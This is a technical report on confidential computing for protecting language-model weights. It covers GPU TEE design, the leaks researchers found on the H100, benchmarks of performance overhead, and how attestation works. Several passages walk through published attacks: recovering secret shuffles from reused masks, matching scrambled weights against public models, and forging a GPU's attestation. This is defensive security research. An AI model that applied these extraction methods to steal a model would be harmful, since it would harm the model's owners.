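NVIDIA's GPU TEE needs a CPU that has its own TEE. NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), requires an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV. It only recommends SEV-SNP over plain SEV, although elsewhere it describes the system as relying on SEV-SNP. A buyer choosing AMD should treat SEV-SNP as a requirement, because without it the hypervisor can tamper with the memory of the virtual machine that controls the GPU.

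The CVM and the GPU have to exchange data over PCIe, which the host controls. Loading a model works roughly as follows.

1. The GPU starts in confidential mode. It checks the signatures on its firmware and blocks the host from most of its control registers and from a protected region that covers most of its memory.
2. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the CVM, agrees on a secret with the GPU and derives separate keys for different kinds of traffic.
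3. The CVM checks the GPU's attestation before letting any program use it.
4. Software in the CVM encrypts the weights and puts the result in a staging buffer, a piece of ordinary memory that both the GPU and the host can read.
5. The GPU copies the ciphertext out of the buffer, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region.

The GPU then computes on the unencrypted weights and returns its answers through a staging buffer in the same way. When the customer has finished, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory before the host regains access.

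NVIDIA encrypts PCIe traffic with AES in a different mode, GCM, which fixes the weaknesses of deterministic encryption. The sender and receiver both keep a counter, and each message uses the next number, so identical messages produce different ciphertexts. Each message also carries an authentication tag. If the host replays an old message, the receiver tries to decrypt it with the current number and the tag check fails.

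Replay protection adds little overhead on a link because messages arrive in order, so both sides need only one running counter for each channel. A processor reads memory in any order, so it would need a separate counter for each line of memory, and Intel decided against that overhead on servers. As a result, a block of weights has stronger cryptographic protection while crossing PCIe than while in the CVM's memory.

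The counter must never repeat a value under the same key. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its August release notes that the application crashes if the counter runs out in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. That mode can't change keys while running, so the customer has to restart the CVM before the counter runs out. A crash is less harmful than reusing a counter value, which can expose the data.

Attaching a GPU can't make up for a weak processor TEE. An H100 system, for example, is at most as secure as the AMD or Intel CVM it is attached to. The CVM holds the model before the GPU does and has full authority to configure the GPU, so anyone who breaks into the CVM can read the weights there or switch off the GPU's protections. The GPU also adds firmware and drivers to the TCB.

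### Unencrypted memory and links on the H100

Unencrypted memory is a less serious gap on the H100 than it would be on a server processor, because the H100's memory chips, called HBM, sit inside the same package as the GPU. A server's main memory usually comes on removable modules, with exposed connections where an attacker can fit an interposer.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) explains that reading the H100 GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) directly would mean opening the package, with a high risk of destroying the chip. The paper treats this attack as out of scope for the GPU. A well-equipped attacker may find encrypted memory on a removable module easier to exploit than unencrypted memory inside a package. But an attacker who reaches the HBM connections would find the data unencrypted.

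NVLink is a bigger concern because it carries data outside the package. Hopper's eight-GPU mode encrypts PCIe traffic but not NVLink traffic, and Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA chose this for speed. NVIDIA limits the mode to servers with exactly eight GPUs and four NVLink switches, and assigns them all to one CVM. This keeps other customers' GPUs off those links, which helps against software attackers, but someone who taps the links or switches could read whatever passes between GPUs, including the intermediate results of a model that spans several of them.

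It isn't clear how far NVIDIA promises protection against physical attacks. Its *Trust & Threat Model* excludes them, but Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper puts "basic physical attacks" in scope and excludes only sophisticated ones. One of the white paper's stated goals is that interposers on PCIe and on the main memory bus can't leak data or code. NVIDIA's own encryption covers PCIe, but NVIDIA depends on Intel's or AMD's encryption for main memory. That encryption is deterministic, and neither company promises that it will withstand physical attack, so NVIDIA can't ensure on its own that the goal is met for main memory.

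### What the H100 leaves exposed on PCIe

NVIDIA publishes little about how its GPU TEE works, and much of the software is closed-source. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the design by modifying the open-source parts of the driver, intercepting calls to the closed-source parts and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. They used one H100 attached to an AMD SEV-SNP guest.

The researchers first tested the firewall around the GPU's control registers. Their program read the whole 16 MB range through which the host normally reaches the registers, making about 4.2 million reads. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned actual values. Some of the registers that returned values are probably needed for routine management, but NVIDIA doesn't document what most registers do, so outsiders can't confirm that all of them are harmless.

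Gu and colleagues then traced six paths along which data moves between the CVM and the GPU.

| Path | What it carries | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Management commands and replies | Contents are encrypted, but queue positions and headers aren't. The host can follow activity and might reorder, repeat or drop commands. |
| Transfers through the control processor | Blocks of driver data | Contents are encrypted. Transfers of 4,096 bytes take visibly longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so timing gives away size. |
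| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | Reports are encrypted. A visible pointer shows when one arrives. |
| Unified virtual memory | Instructions for moving data automatically between main memory and the GPU | The working channels are encrypted. The channel that sets them up has an open queue, although signatures should stop altered commands. |
| Memory wiping | Orders to erase freed GPU memory | Orders are signed but readable. The signal that says a wipe has finished has no protection. |
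| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs | Weights, other user data and program code | Unknown, because the software is closed. |

Most of the leaks reveal activity rather than content. A host watching the command queue could learn what kind of operation is under way, but not the weights or the prompt. The integrity gaps are more worrying in principle. For example, if the host can forge the signal that a wipe has finished, the driver might treat memory as clean before it is. Gu and colleagues present this kind of tampering as a possibility and did not use it to steal a model. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

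The wiping signal is unprotected because the security processor that does the wiping can decrypt and verify messages but can't encrypt them. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the queue information as well as the commands, and hiding differences in timing. They attribute many of the gaps to older software that NVIDIA wrote before it treated the host as hostile and now has to update piece by piece.

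The CUDA path matters most to a model owner, but it is the one path Gu and colleagues could not check. They saw the closed software fetch encryption keys and inferred that it must encrypt the weights, but they call this speculation.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, supply part of the missing evidence. They monitored the decryption software while moving 8.25 GiB of data from a B200 to its CVM. The software made 17,505 calls covering 8.44 GiB, which suggests that it decrypted essentially all the traffic. They tested only one direction, on a newer GPU, and were studying speed rather than auditing security. Even so, the result is good evidence that NVIDIA encrypts bulk data on this path.

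### What Blackwell encrypts

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, adds NVLink encryption. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that it covers traffic among up to eight GPUs in one CVM. However, the release notes from the same month limited each B200 CVM to a single GPU, a restriction NVIDIA called temporary. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported eight B200s working with NVLink encryption under a newer driver. NVIDIA now lists the feature for both the B200 and the later B300, and Asad and Grunseid measured it on eight B200s in June 2026.

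Chrapek and colleagues claimed that the B100 encrypts the GPU's own memory (HBM), but the claim is untested and they cited no source for it. NVIDIA's white paper doesn't clearly support it either. The white paper mentions keys for encrypting "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could refer to HBM, but it lists only NVLink encryption, not HBM encryption, among Blackwell's improvements.

According to the release notes, the RTX PRO 6000, another Blackwell GPU, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips. The entry for the B200 lists no such encryption. This may be because the RTX PRO 6000 has its memory outside the package, where an attacker could reach the wires, while the B200, like the H100, has HBM inside the package.

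Asad and Grunseid don't settle whether the GPU's memory (HBM) is encrypted. Their introduction says that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of what the system encrypts covers only PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink. They also found almost no slowdown in the GPU's own calculations, whereas Chrapek and colleagues had expected memory encryption to slow the B100. The lack of slowdown is weak evidence against HBM encryption, since a fast enough hardware engine could encrypt the memory without a noticeable delay.

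The claim about NVLink is therefore right, but the claim about HBM is unsupported for the B200 and probably also for the B100. A buyer who needs encrypted HBM should get a written statement from NVIDIA for the exact product.

On PCIe, Blackwell still uses staging buffers in practice. NVIDIA designed it to support a newer method in which the hardware encrypts the link and the GPU can access the CVM's private memory directly. This would remove the buffers and much of the software that decides what to encrypt, leaving fewer chances to expose data. The processor, the GPU and the operating system must all support the newer method, and Gu and colleagues date the first support in the Linux kernel to February 2026.

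NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area to 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. NVIDIA says the system protects GPU memory, but that could mean encryption or access control.

### Which protections every type provides

Confidentiality against software attacks from the host is the most widely shared protection, since every type in the table is designed to stop ordinary host software from reading protected memory, whether or not that memory is encrypted. The strength of confidentiality against a host adversary with physical access varies a lot. Client SGX encrypts every write differently, the server processors use deterministic encryption, the H100 relies on its packaging, and a TrustZone device may have no memory encryption.

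All of them also protect integrity in the sense that host software can't overwrite protected memory. The H100's command queues are a partial exception, since the host may be able to reorder operations without changing their contents. Only client SGX in this table clearly protects integrity in the broader sense that includes detecting old data replayed on the memory bus, and its protected memory is far too small for a modern language model.

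SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, CCA and NVIDIA's GPUs all support attestation. Arm's definition of TrustZone does not include it, although some device makers add their own version. With a GPU, the customer needs valid reports from two vendors, because a genuine GPU gives no protection if the CVM it is attached to is fake.

Taken literally, the 2024 claim about all TEEs is wrong for TrustZone, which Chrapek and colleagues include in their list but which can't be relied on for the attestation report in step 3 of their flow. The claim fairly describes the protection that the other types are designed to provide against a software adversary on the host. It doesn't extend to a physical adversary, because the designs differ too much in what they do once someone opens the machine.

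## Can every type hold a whole model, and what is lost when only part of it is protected?

Server TEEs can hold a whole language model and run it at close to normal speed. TrustZone on a typical phone and the client version of SGX have too little protected memory to hold one. Engineers have tried running part of the model inside the TEE and the rest on an unprotected GPU, but researchers have broken many of these schemes.

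### What it costs to protect a whole model

The table shows how much a TEE slows down a whole model. Chrapek and colleagues measured the Intel processors and the H100, Asad and Grunseid measured the B200s, and NVIDIA measured its own B300. The baseline is the same machine without a virtual machine for the Intel figures, and the same kind of machine with confidential computing switched off for the GPU figures.

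| Hardware | Model and workload | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| SGX, one processor | Llama 2 7B, 1,024 tokens in and 128 out | 4.80–6.15% |
| TDX, one processor | The same | 5.51–10.68% |
| SGX, two processors | Llama 2 | Up to 230% |
| TDX, two processors | Llama 2 | 12.11–23.81% |
| One H100 | Llama 2 7B, various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3 8B | 34–39% |
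| One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5 72B | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Four B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, patched software | The same | About 3% |
| Eight B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | 14.4% |
| Eight B200s | Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | About 10–13% |
| B300 server, patched software | Qwen3.5 397B, 1,024 or 8,192 tokens in and 1,024 out | 1.0–7.5% |

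Most of these overheads are small enough that a bank worried about losing its model would probably accept them. The largest come mainly from software that handles the TEE badly, and only partly from the encryption.

### Where the time goes on a processor

With one processor, much of the slowdown comes from memory encryption. Chrapek and colleagues timed each part of the model under TDX and found that the parts that move the most data added the most time. Handling more requests together reduces the overhead, to about 2% with 64 requests at once, because the processor does more arithmetic on each piece of data it decrypts. Very long inputs raise it again because the processor has to keep re-reading the intermediate results stored for the earlier text.

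TDX also uses virtualisation, which adds a step every time the guest looks up a memory address. An unprotected virtual machine was 1.82–5.38% slower than the bare machine, and TDX was 3.02–7.01% slower than the unprotected virtual machine. A cloud customer would be renting a virtual machine anyway, so the second range is the better estimate of the slowdown from the security. SGX does slightly better on one processor because it avoids virtualisation.

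SGX does far worse on two processors, where an overhead of 230% means that a job takes more than three times as long. In a two-processor server, each processor has its own memory and reaches the other's over a slower link, which Intel encrypts. Operating systems normally try to keep data next to the processor that uses it, but SGX presents all the memory to the program as one pool, so the data can end up beside one processor while half the work happens on the other. TDX handles this better, but it did not apply the researchers' settings for where to put the data. It also used 2 MB memory pages instead of the 1 GB pages they requested. The smaller pages require more address lookups, which slow the job by up to about 5%.

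These problems matter most for larger models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 needed both processors and took more than 200 milliseconds per token, roughly the time a person needs to read a word. The 7-billion-parameter version took well under 200 milliseconds on one processor. Intel offers a setting that splits each processor's memory into smaller regions to speed up machine learning. This setting raised the TEE overhead from about 5% to 42% until the researchers turned it off.

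A processor TEE can still be cheaper for a small model with few users. Chrapek and colleagues found that, at Google's prices for spare capacity, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as TDX for one request at a time, but about the same for 128 at once. Longer inputs also lowered the GPU's cost relative to TDX.

### Where the time goes on a GPU

The processor sends work to the GPU, and in confidential mode it does so over an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one piece of work took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, sends about 185 pieces of work per generation step, which adds more than 2 milliseconds to each step. With a 9-billion-parameter model on one B200 and eight requests at a time, throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second in confidential mode.

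The GPU also has to copy each new token back to the processor. Normally it starts on the next token during the copy, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish. This wait accounts for most of the 34–39% in the table.

Both problems have software fixes. The serving program can record a whole step in advance and submit it in one go, and a separate thread can do the copying. The table's before and after figures come from different models, and a fixed delay matters less to a larger model because each step takes longer. But Asad and Grunseid also report that the fix for copying cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without confidential computing, so the fixes probably account for most of the improvement.

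These changes weren't yet standard in the main serving programs when Asad and Grunseid ran their tests in June 2026, and NVIDIA used patched software for its figures. A buyer who installs the ordinary version could lose a third of the GPU's speed and blame the hardware. Chrapek and colleagues measured a much smaller loss, but they used a different GPU (an H100), a different model and an older version of vLLM, so the results are hard to compare.

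### Does the low overhead carry over to many GPUs?

It does within one server, at least for long answers. When several GPUs share a model, they must also encrypt the data they send each other over NVLink. On Blackwell, this encryption reduces the link's bandwidth by 10–18%, and small messages take about four times as long to arrive. How much that matters depends on how often the GPUs need to exchange data.

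The GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt and much less for each token of the answer. With a 1,024-token prompt, the overhead on eight B200s was 14.4% for a 256-token answer, and it shrank as the answer got longer. A service that classifies documents with one-word answers should therefore have a higher overhead than a chatbot. Training requires constant communication between GPUs, which explains its 10–13% overhead, and one training run that used 8-bit numbers took 24% longer.

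The overhead also depends on how engineers divide the model. They can split every layer across GPUs, which then combine their results at each layer. With MiniMax-M2.7 divided partly this way over four GPUs, the overhead grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as the prompt grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.5 397B are both mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for any given token, so engineers can instead put different sub-networks on different GPUs. Qwen3.5 397B ran that way on eight GPUs, and its overhead fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. The models and the number of GPUs differed, but both trends are in the direction we would expect from the amount of traffic.

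NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal speed, and its own results range from 92.5% to 99%. These figures agree well with Asad and Grunseid's results. But NVIDIA sells the hardware, and Asad and Grunseid work at the company Confidential.ai, so measurements from someone with less at stake would be welcome.

None of these tests shows that the overhead stays low when one model spans several servers. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly through their network cards. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to go from the GPU to its processor, across the network to the other processor, and then to the other GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect. Chrapek and colleagues cite 3 GB per second between confidential H100 machines, against 40 GB normally, and say that encrypting the network traffic can add an overhead of up to 90%. A company that puts a full copy of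 the model on every server avoids the problem, since the copies exchange little data. The problem remains for a model too big for one server until processors, GPUs and network cards all support a newer standard for bringing devices inside the protected area.

### TEEs that are too small

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, say TrustZone usually has 16 to 64 MB of memory. One of the large matrices in one layer of Llama 3 8B takes 112 MB, and the model has 32 layers.

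Speed and price are obstacles as well as memory. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) used a TDX machine with plenty of memory and still found that a GPU ran small language models 10 to 27 times faster. Cheap GPUs have no TEE. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave the price of an H100, which has a TEE, as about $30,000 in June 2024, compared with less than $2,000 for a gaming card without one.

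A developer who wants to put a secret model on customers' phones or ordinary PCs has a strong incentive to try partial shielding, running only some of the model inside the TEE. Chrapek and colleagues assumed that the whole model would be inside when they proposed their flow in 2024. With partial shielding, attestation still covers the code in the TEE, but it does not cover the GPU, which does most of the computation.

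### Masking the data

Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, worked out how to use an untrusted GPU without showing it the user's data. Nearly all the work in a neural network consists of multiplying a list of numbers, *x*, by a matrix of weights, *W*. Multiplication by a matrix is linear, so for any other list *r*:

*W*(*x* + *r*) = *Wx* + *Wr*

The TEE can therefore use *r* as a mask.

1. Before any user arrives, the TEE picks a random *r* and computes *Wr*.
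2. When the input *x* arrives, the TEE adds the mask and sends *x* + *r* to the GPU.
3. The GPU does the multiplication and returns *W*(*x* + *r*).
4. The TEE subtracts *Wr*, which leaves *Wx*. It does the small non-linear steps itself and repeats the process for the next layer.

If *r* is truly random and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime, the *x* + *r* sent to the GPU contains no information about *x*. Tramèr and Boneh tested this on image-recognition networks and got 4 to 11 times the throughput of running everything in SGX.

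To catch a GPU that returns wrong answers, the TEE also keeps a secret list of random numbers, *s*. Multiplying the GPU's answer by *s* should give the same number as multiplying the original input by *Ws*, which the TEE has computed in advance. This check takes far less work than redoing the multiplication, and a wrong answer almost never passes it.

Slalom has two limitations that shaped later work. First, it protects the user's input but not the weights, because the GPU needs *W* to do the multiplication. Second, each mask is safe to use only once, and step 1 requires the TEE to do the slow multiplication itself for every new mask. Slalom therefore saves users time only if the TEE has idle periods in which to do this work in advance.

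Later systems tried to hide the weights as well. TransLinkGuard, for example, shuffles the rows of a weight matrix before giving it to the GPU. The multiplication is then correct only if the input numbers are shuffled in the same order, which is kept secret inside the TEE. The GPU holds the input before the TEE shuffles it, so an attacker who controls the host could find the order by comparing the shuffled and unshuffled inputs. To prevent this, the TEE adds a mask to the input before shuffling it.

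### Why a reused mask leaks

Preparing a fresh mask for every token is too slow for a language model. Saini and colleagues measured more than 70 milliseconds for each layer of Llama 3 8B, or over 2 seconds per token. A faster method is to store a few masks along with their effects and mix them in random proportions for each token.

Suppose a toy system handles lists of three numbers and stores one mask, (1, 2, 3), which it multiplies by a new random number each time. Its secret shuffle moves the first number to the end, so (*a*, *b*, *c*) becomes (*b*, *c*, *a*). The attacker controls the GPU, so they can choose what the TEE receives.

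| Attacker's input | Mask added by the TEE | Result after shuffling | What is left after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 4 × (1, 2, 3) | (8, 12, 4) | Nothing |
| (1, 0, 0) | 5 × (1, 2, 3) | (10, 15, 6) | (0, 0, 1) |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 × (1, 2, 3) | (5, 6, 2) | (1, 0, 0) |

The all-zero input gives the attacker the shuffled mask. Since (8, 12, 4) is 4 × (2, 3, 1), every later mask must also be a multiple of (2, 3, 1). In the second row, the only multiple that leaves a single 1 and two zeros when subtracted is 5 × (2, 3, 1), so the first number must have moved to third place. The third row shows that the second number moved to first place, and the attacker now knows the whole shuffle. If the TEE had picked three new random numbers each time, the result (10, 15, 6) could have come from any input and any shuffle.

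Real systems store more masks, but the attack hardly changes. Saini and colleagues used 10 masks, so they needed about 10 all-zero inputs to learn every mixture and then one input for each position in the list. For Llama 3 8B they needed 14,346 inputs, and they recovered one layer's secrets in about 6.2 minutes on a single processor thread. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. One layer took 25.4 minutes for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 100.7 minutes for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

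The recovered copy of Llama 3 8B scored 82.34% on a mathematics test, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because the thief no longer needed the TEE.

Storing more masks slows the attack proportionally, but memory limits how many can be stored. A 128 MB TEE has room for at most 56 masks per layer with this model. Choosing a random subset of the masks each time doesn't help either, since the attacker only has to collect more samples. Fresh masks stop the attack, but in a test with a 128-token prompt they raised the wait for the first token from 3.61 seconds to 187 seconds.

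Saini and colleagues also defeated the integrity check in two other systems, Soter and TSQP. These systems mix the real data with test questions whose answers are already stored in the TEE. They build each test from the same 10 stored examples, so an attacker can learn to recognise the tests, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else. Slalom also reuses a secret in its check, but this is safe because the secret, the list *s*, never leaves the TEE.

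Saini and colleagues attacked their own simulations of these systems rather than the original software. Soter and TSQP openly rely on stored examples. They argue that TransLinkGuard would need stored masks to run at a usable speed, so their attack breaks the practical version of that design but not every possible version. They also assumed that the TEE had no flaws. No chip maker could fix the weakness they exploited, because it lies in what the TEE sends out.

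### Attackers who already have most of the model

Companies usually make a private model by fine-tuning a public one, which an attacker can also download. This undermines another kind of partial shielding, in which the TEE holds only the supposedly sensitive layers or weights and the GPU holds the rest unprotected.

Li and colleagues sorted the schemes published from 2018 to 2023 into five kinds, according to which parts of the model they shield, and attacked one scheme of each kind. They filled in the hidden parts using a public model and measured the accuracy of the stolen copy. The attack does fairly badly against a model entirely inside a TEE, where the attacker sees only the answers. With partial shielding, the stolen copy was 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as the copy stolen from a fully shielded model. With no protection it was 4.57 times as accurate, so the weakest of these schemes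 achieved almost nothing. Li and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning the model before choosing which parts to shield, because fine-tuning spreads the private information over the whole model and no small part then contains all the secrets.

Scrambling the exposed weights doesn't solve this by itself. If we think of each column of weights as an arrow, fine-tuning usually turns the arrow only slightly. Many schemes then shuffle the columns and multiply each by a secret number, which changes only the order and length of the arrows. An attacker can match each scrambled arrow to the one in the public model that points in nearly the same direction. The ArrowMatch attack did this in 2025, and its inventors proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes each arrow's direction by adding a different multiple of one secret arrow.

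Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke ArrowCloak after about a year, using only the public model and the scrambled weights. The pieces ArrowCloak adds all point along the same line, which is much the same mistake as reusing a mask. An attacker can find that line with a standard technique for finding patterns in a matrix, then subtract it. Liu and colleagues matched at least 99.92% of the columns, and their copies of three classification models gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39–99.54% of test inputs. The models, such as GPT-2 and BERT, were small by current standards, but the method does not obviously depend on size.

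Using many secret arrows instead of one helps somewhat. With 512 arrows, the copy of BERT agreed with the original only 48.05% of the time, although the attack still matched nearly every column. Using more arrows also gives the TEE more work, which defeats the purpose of offloading. The ArrowCloak paper argued that breaking the scheme was as hard as solving a well-known problem in cryptography. Proving this requires showing that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve that problem. Liu and colleagues point out that the paper only rewrote ArrowCloak to look like the problem, which doesn't prove that ArrowCloak is hard to break.

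*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) derives one attack that covers the whole family of scrambling methods and proposes two additions to close the leaks. After ArrowCloak, a developer should probably wait for other people to attack these additions before trusting them with a valuable model.

### Better ways to split, and a way to avoid splitting

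Li and colleagues' own scheme divides the model before training. The GPU runs an unmodified public model, and the TEE runs small extra pieces that the company trains on its private data. The exposed part contains no secrets, since anyone can download it. They found that attacks were no more successful than against a fully shielded model, with about a tenth of the computation inside the TEE. They extended the method to language models by using LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that adds small matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. This is the most convincing of the splitting schemes, but it only works for a company that starts from a public model, because a model trained from scratch has no public part to expose.

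SpliTEE, built by Batan Arachchige and colleagues, does not hide the weights. It follows Slalom's steps with TDX and an ordinary GPU, but its masks are random noise of a carefully chosen size, so the model can keep its normal arithmetic. The researchers could reconstruct about 80% of a prompt from the data exposed to the GPU when no noise was added, but did little better than guessing common words when it was. The system ran nearly twice as fast as TDX alone and up to 43% faster than a version of Slalom for language models.

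SpliTEE assumes that the company running the server already knows the weights and that its GPU computes correctly, though it may expose the data. These assumptions are plausible for a chatbot company that wants to reassure its users, but they don't fit the bank that wants to hide its model from a cloud provider. SpliTEE also drops Slalom's integrity check, so a hostile host could return wrong results undetected. Doubling the speed closes only a small part of the 10- to 27-fold gap between TDX and a GPU. Where a GPU with its own TEE is available, running the whole model on it is faster and safer.

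*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does something similar on phones by bringing the AI accelerator inside the protected area, so that nothing has to leave that area. A small trusted hypervisor runs the model in a protected virtual machine and gives that machine sole use of the accelerator while it is needed. The hypervisor blocks other devices from the machine's memory and resets the accelerator before anyone else can use it. This works on existing chips without changes to the chip maker's software.

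On a small image-recognition model, ASGARD added 2.01% to the running time and was 4.3 times as fast as a simulated version of ShadowNet, a masking scheme for phones. Its overhead was at first higher on models that often switch between the accelerator and the processor, because each switch can require leaving the protected machine and returning. For one small text model the overhead was 33.88%, which Moon and colleagues cut to 3.26% by grouping the switches.

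These models are tiny compared with a modern language model, and the tests gave the protected machine only 512 MB of memory, so they don't show that ASGARD could run a modern language model at a useful speed. ASGARD also protects only against software attacks. Moon and colleagues exclude attackers who tamper with the accelerator or its connections, which is awkward because the developer may want to keep out the phone's owner.

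## How does a remote party know that the model runs in a genuine environment?

A bank that puts its whole model in a rented TEE never sees the machine. It receives a block of signed data over a network that the host controls, and must decide from that data whether to release the key to its model. The verifier, which examines the data, may be the bank's own software or a service the bank trusts.

### From the chip to the model's key

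In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina describe how this works in their product Cocos AI, which lets several organisations compute on private data inside CVMs. The bank's version, with a key server added at the end, would work as follows.

1. The key server picks a random number and sends it to the CVM. A number used only once like this is called a nonce, and it stops the host from answering with an old report.
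2. Software in the CVM generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. It hashes the public key together with the nonce.
3. The hardware produces a report with the measurement of the software, the firmware version and the chip's identifier. It also copies in the hash from step 2, in a field that the software may fill as it likes. AMD's security firmware then signs the report. On Intel chips, a special enclave signs it.
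4. The verifier checks the signature. On AMD chips, one certificate links the chip's signing key to an intermediate key, and another links that to AMD's root key.
5. The verifier compares the report with a policy, which lists the expected fingerprints of the firmware, bootloader and kernel and the oldest acceptable firmware version. It also recomputes the hash from step 2.
6. The key server sends the CVM the key to the weights, encrypted with the CVM's public key.

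Checking the firmware version matters because a genuine chip with a known security hole still produces a valid signature. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, explain that AMD's firmware derives the signing key from secrets unique to the chip and from the firmware version, so a chip running old firmware doesn't have the key for a newer version. Attestation depends on the signing key staying secret, but researchers have stolen such keys both with software and with an interposer.

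The verifier can also fail when the hardware works correctly. In August 2026, Cocos AI disclosed that its check for AMD chips could accept a report whose free field was empty or missing. Such a report isn't tied to the nonce or to the CVM's key, so the verifier might accept somebody else's genuine report. In the same month, Edgeless Systems disclosed a bug in Contrast, its product for running customers' software in CVMs. Contrast's automatically generated policies missed some substitutions of that software. On the usual ten-point severity scale, the Cocos AI bug scored 9.1 and the Contrast bug at least 9.0.

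### The GPU's separate report

A GPU TEE has its own signing key, certified by NVIDIA, and produces its own report. Valid reports from the CPU and the GPU don't prove that the two chips are working together. A hostile host could forward a report from a genuine H100 in another server while the bank's CVM is connected to a GPU with its protections switched off.

So the CVM itself has to check the GPU. Its driver requests a report with a fresh nonce and agrees encryption keys with the same GPU, which proves its identity with its certified key. If the host later swaps in another GPU, the replacement won't have these keys and can't read the weights. The CVM has to repeat the check and key agreement for every GPU it uses, because any unprotected GPU would expose its share of the model.

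The bank can't watch this exchange, but the processor's report includes a measurement of the software that contains the program carrying it out. The bank therefore needs to confirm, before deployment, that this program refuses to load the model when the GPU fails the check. If the bank also wants to inspect the GPU's report, the CVM can include a hash of that report in the free field of its own.

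### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that software with a particular fingerprint started on a genuine chip of a particular kind and firmware version, and that the chip signed the report after the verifier sent its nonce. Many buyers probably assume it proves more than this.

It doesn't prove that the software is harmless. A program that copies every prompt to its owner has a fingerprint like any other program.

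Attestation also doesn't prove where the machine is or who has it. Sardar (2025) points out in *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing* that public cloud customers have only the provider's word for a machine's location and identity. The attestation report contains a chip identifier, but to use it the bank would need a trustworthy list of which chips are in which data centre. Without that list, or a separate proof of location, the bank can't tell a server in a data centre from the same model of server in a thief's garage.

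Sardar (2026) notes in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* that attestation describes the TEE only at the moment of signing. If an attacker exploits a bug in the serving program a minute later, the report won't show it. Requesting a new report every hour helps only if something in the TEE measures what has changed, because the start-up fingerprint stays the same. But later reports can cover things that weren't there at start-up, including the weights.

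A valid report doesn't guarantee a strong key, because the chip signs whatever the software puts in the free field without checking how the software made it. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues give the example of a flaw that let AMD's Zen 5 processors return numbers that weren't random enough while signalling success. If a CVM built its private key from such numbers, an attacker could guess the key even though the report was valid.

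### Who has read the code?

Unlike the bank, which chose its own software, a member of the public who uses a chatbot sees only a string of digits. To know what software the digits identify, that person needs either the source code or a statement from someone who has read it. The source code is enough only if outsiders can compile it into exactly the same bytes, because otherwise the fingerprints won't match.

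Apple has gone furthest in this direction. According to Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build of its Private Cloud Compute system in a public log, and users' devices connect only to servers whose measurements appear in that log. Researchers can also run the software in a virtual environment that Apple supplies. Apple could still publish a bad build, but it couldn't secretly give one user a special version.

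Most model providers are reluctant to publish their serving code because it contains much of what makes their models cheap to run. A private audit is the obvious compromise. It lets the user trust an auditor instead of the provider, which is an improvement, but auditors miss flaws. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's Private Processing, a system for running AI on WhatsApp messages. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reports that the review missed an attack that Sardar's team later found by building a mathematical model of the protocol.

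### A genuine report on the wrong connection

The attack that Trail of Bits missed exploits a gap between attestation and TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. When a client connects to a server, the two perform a Diffie–Hellman exchange, sending each other values from which both can compute a shared secret but an eavesdropper can't. The client doesn't yet know who it shares the secret with. The server then sends a certificate that links its name to a public key, and signs a record of the exchange with the matching private key. These opening steps are called the handshake.

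Attested TLS adds an attestation report to TLS so the client learns what software the server is running. Many designs send the report during the handshake, and Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his colleagues have described two attacks on these designs.

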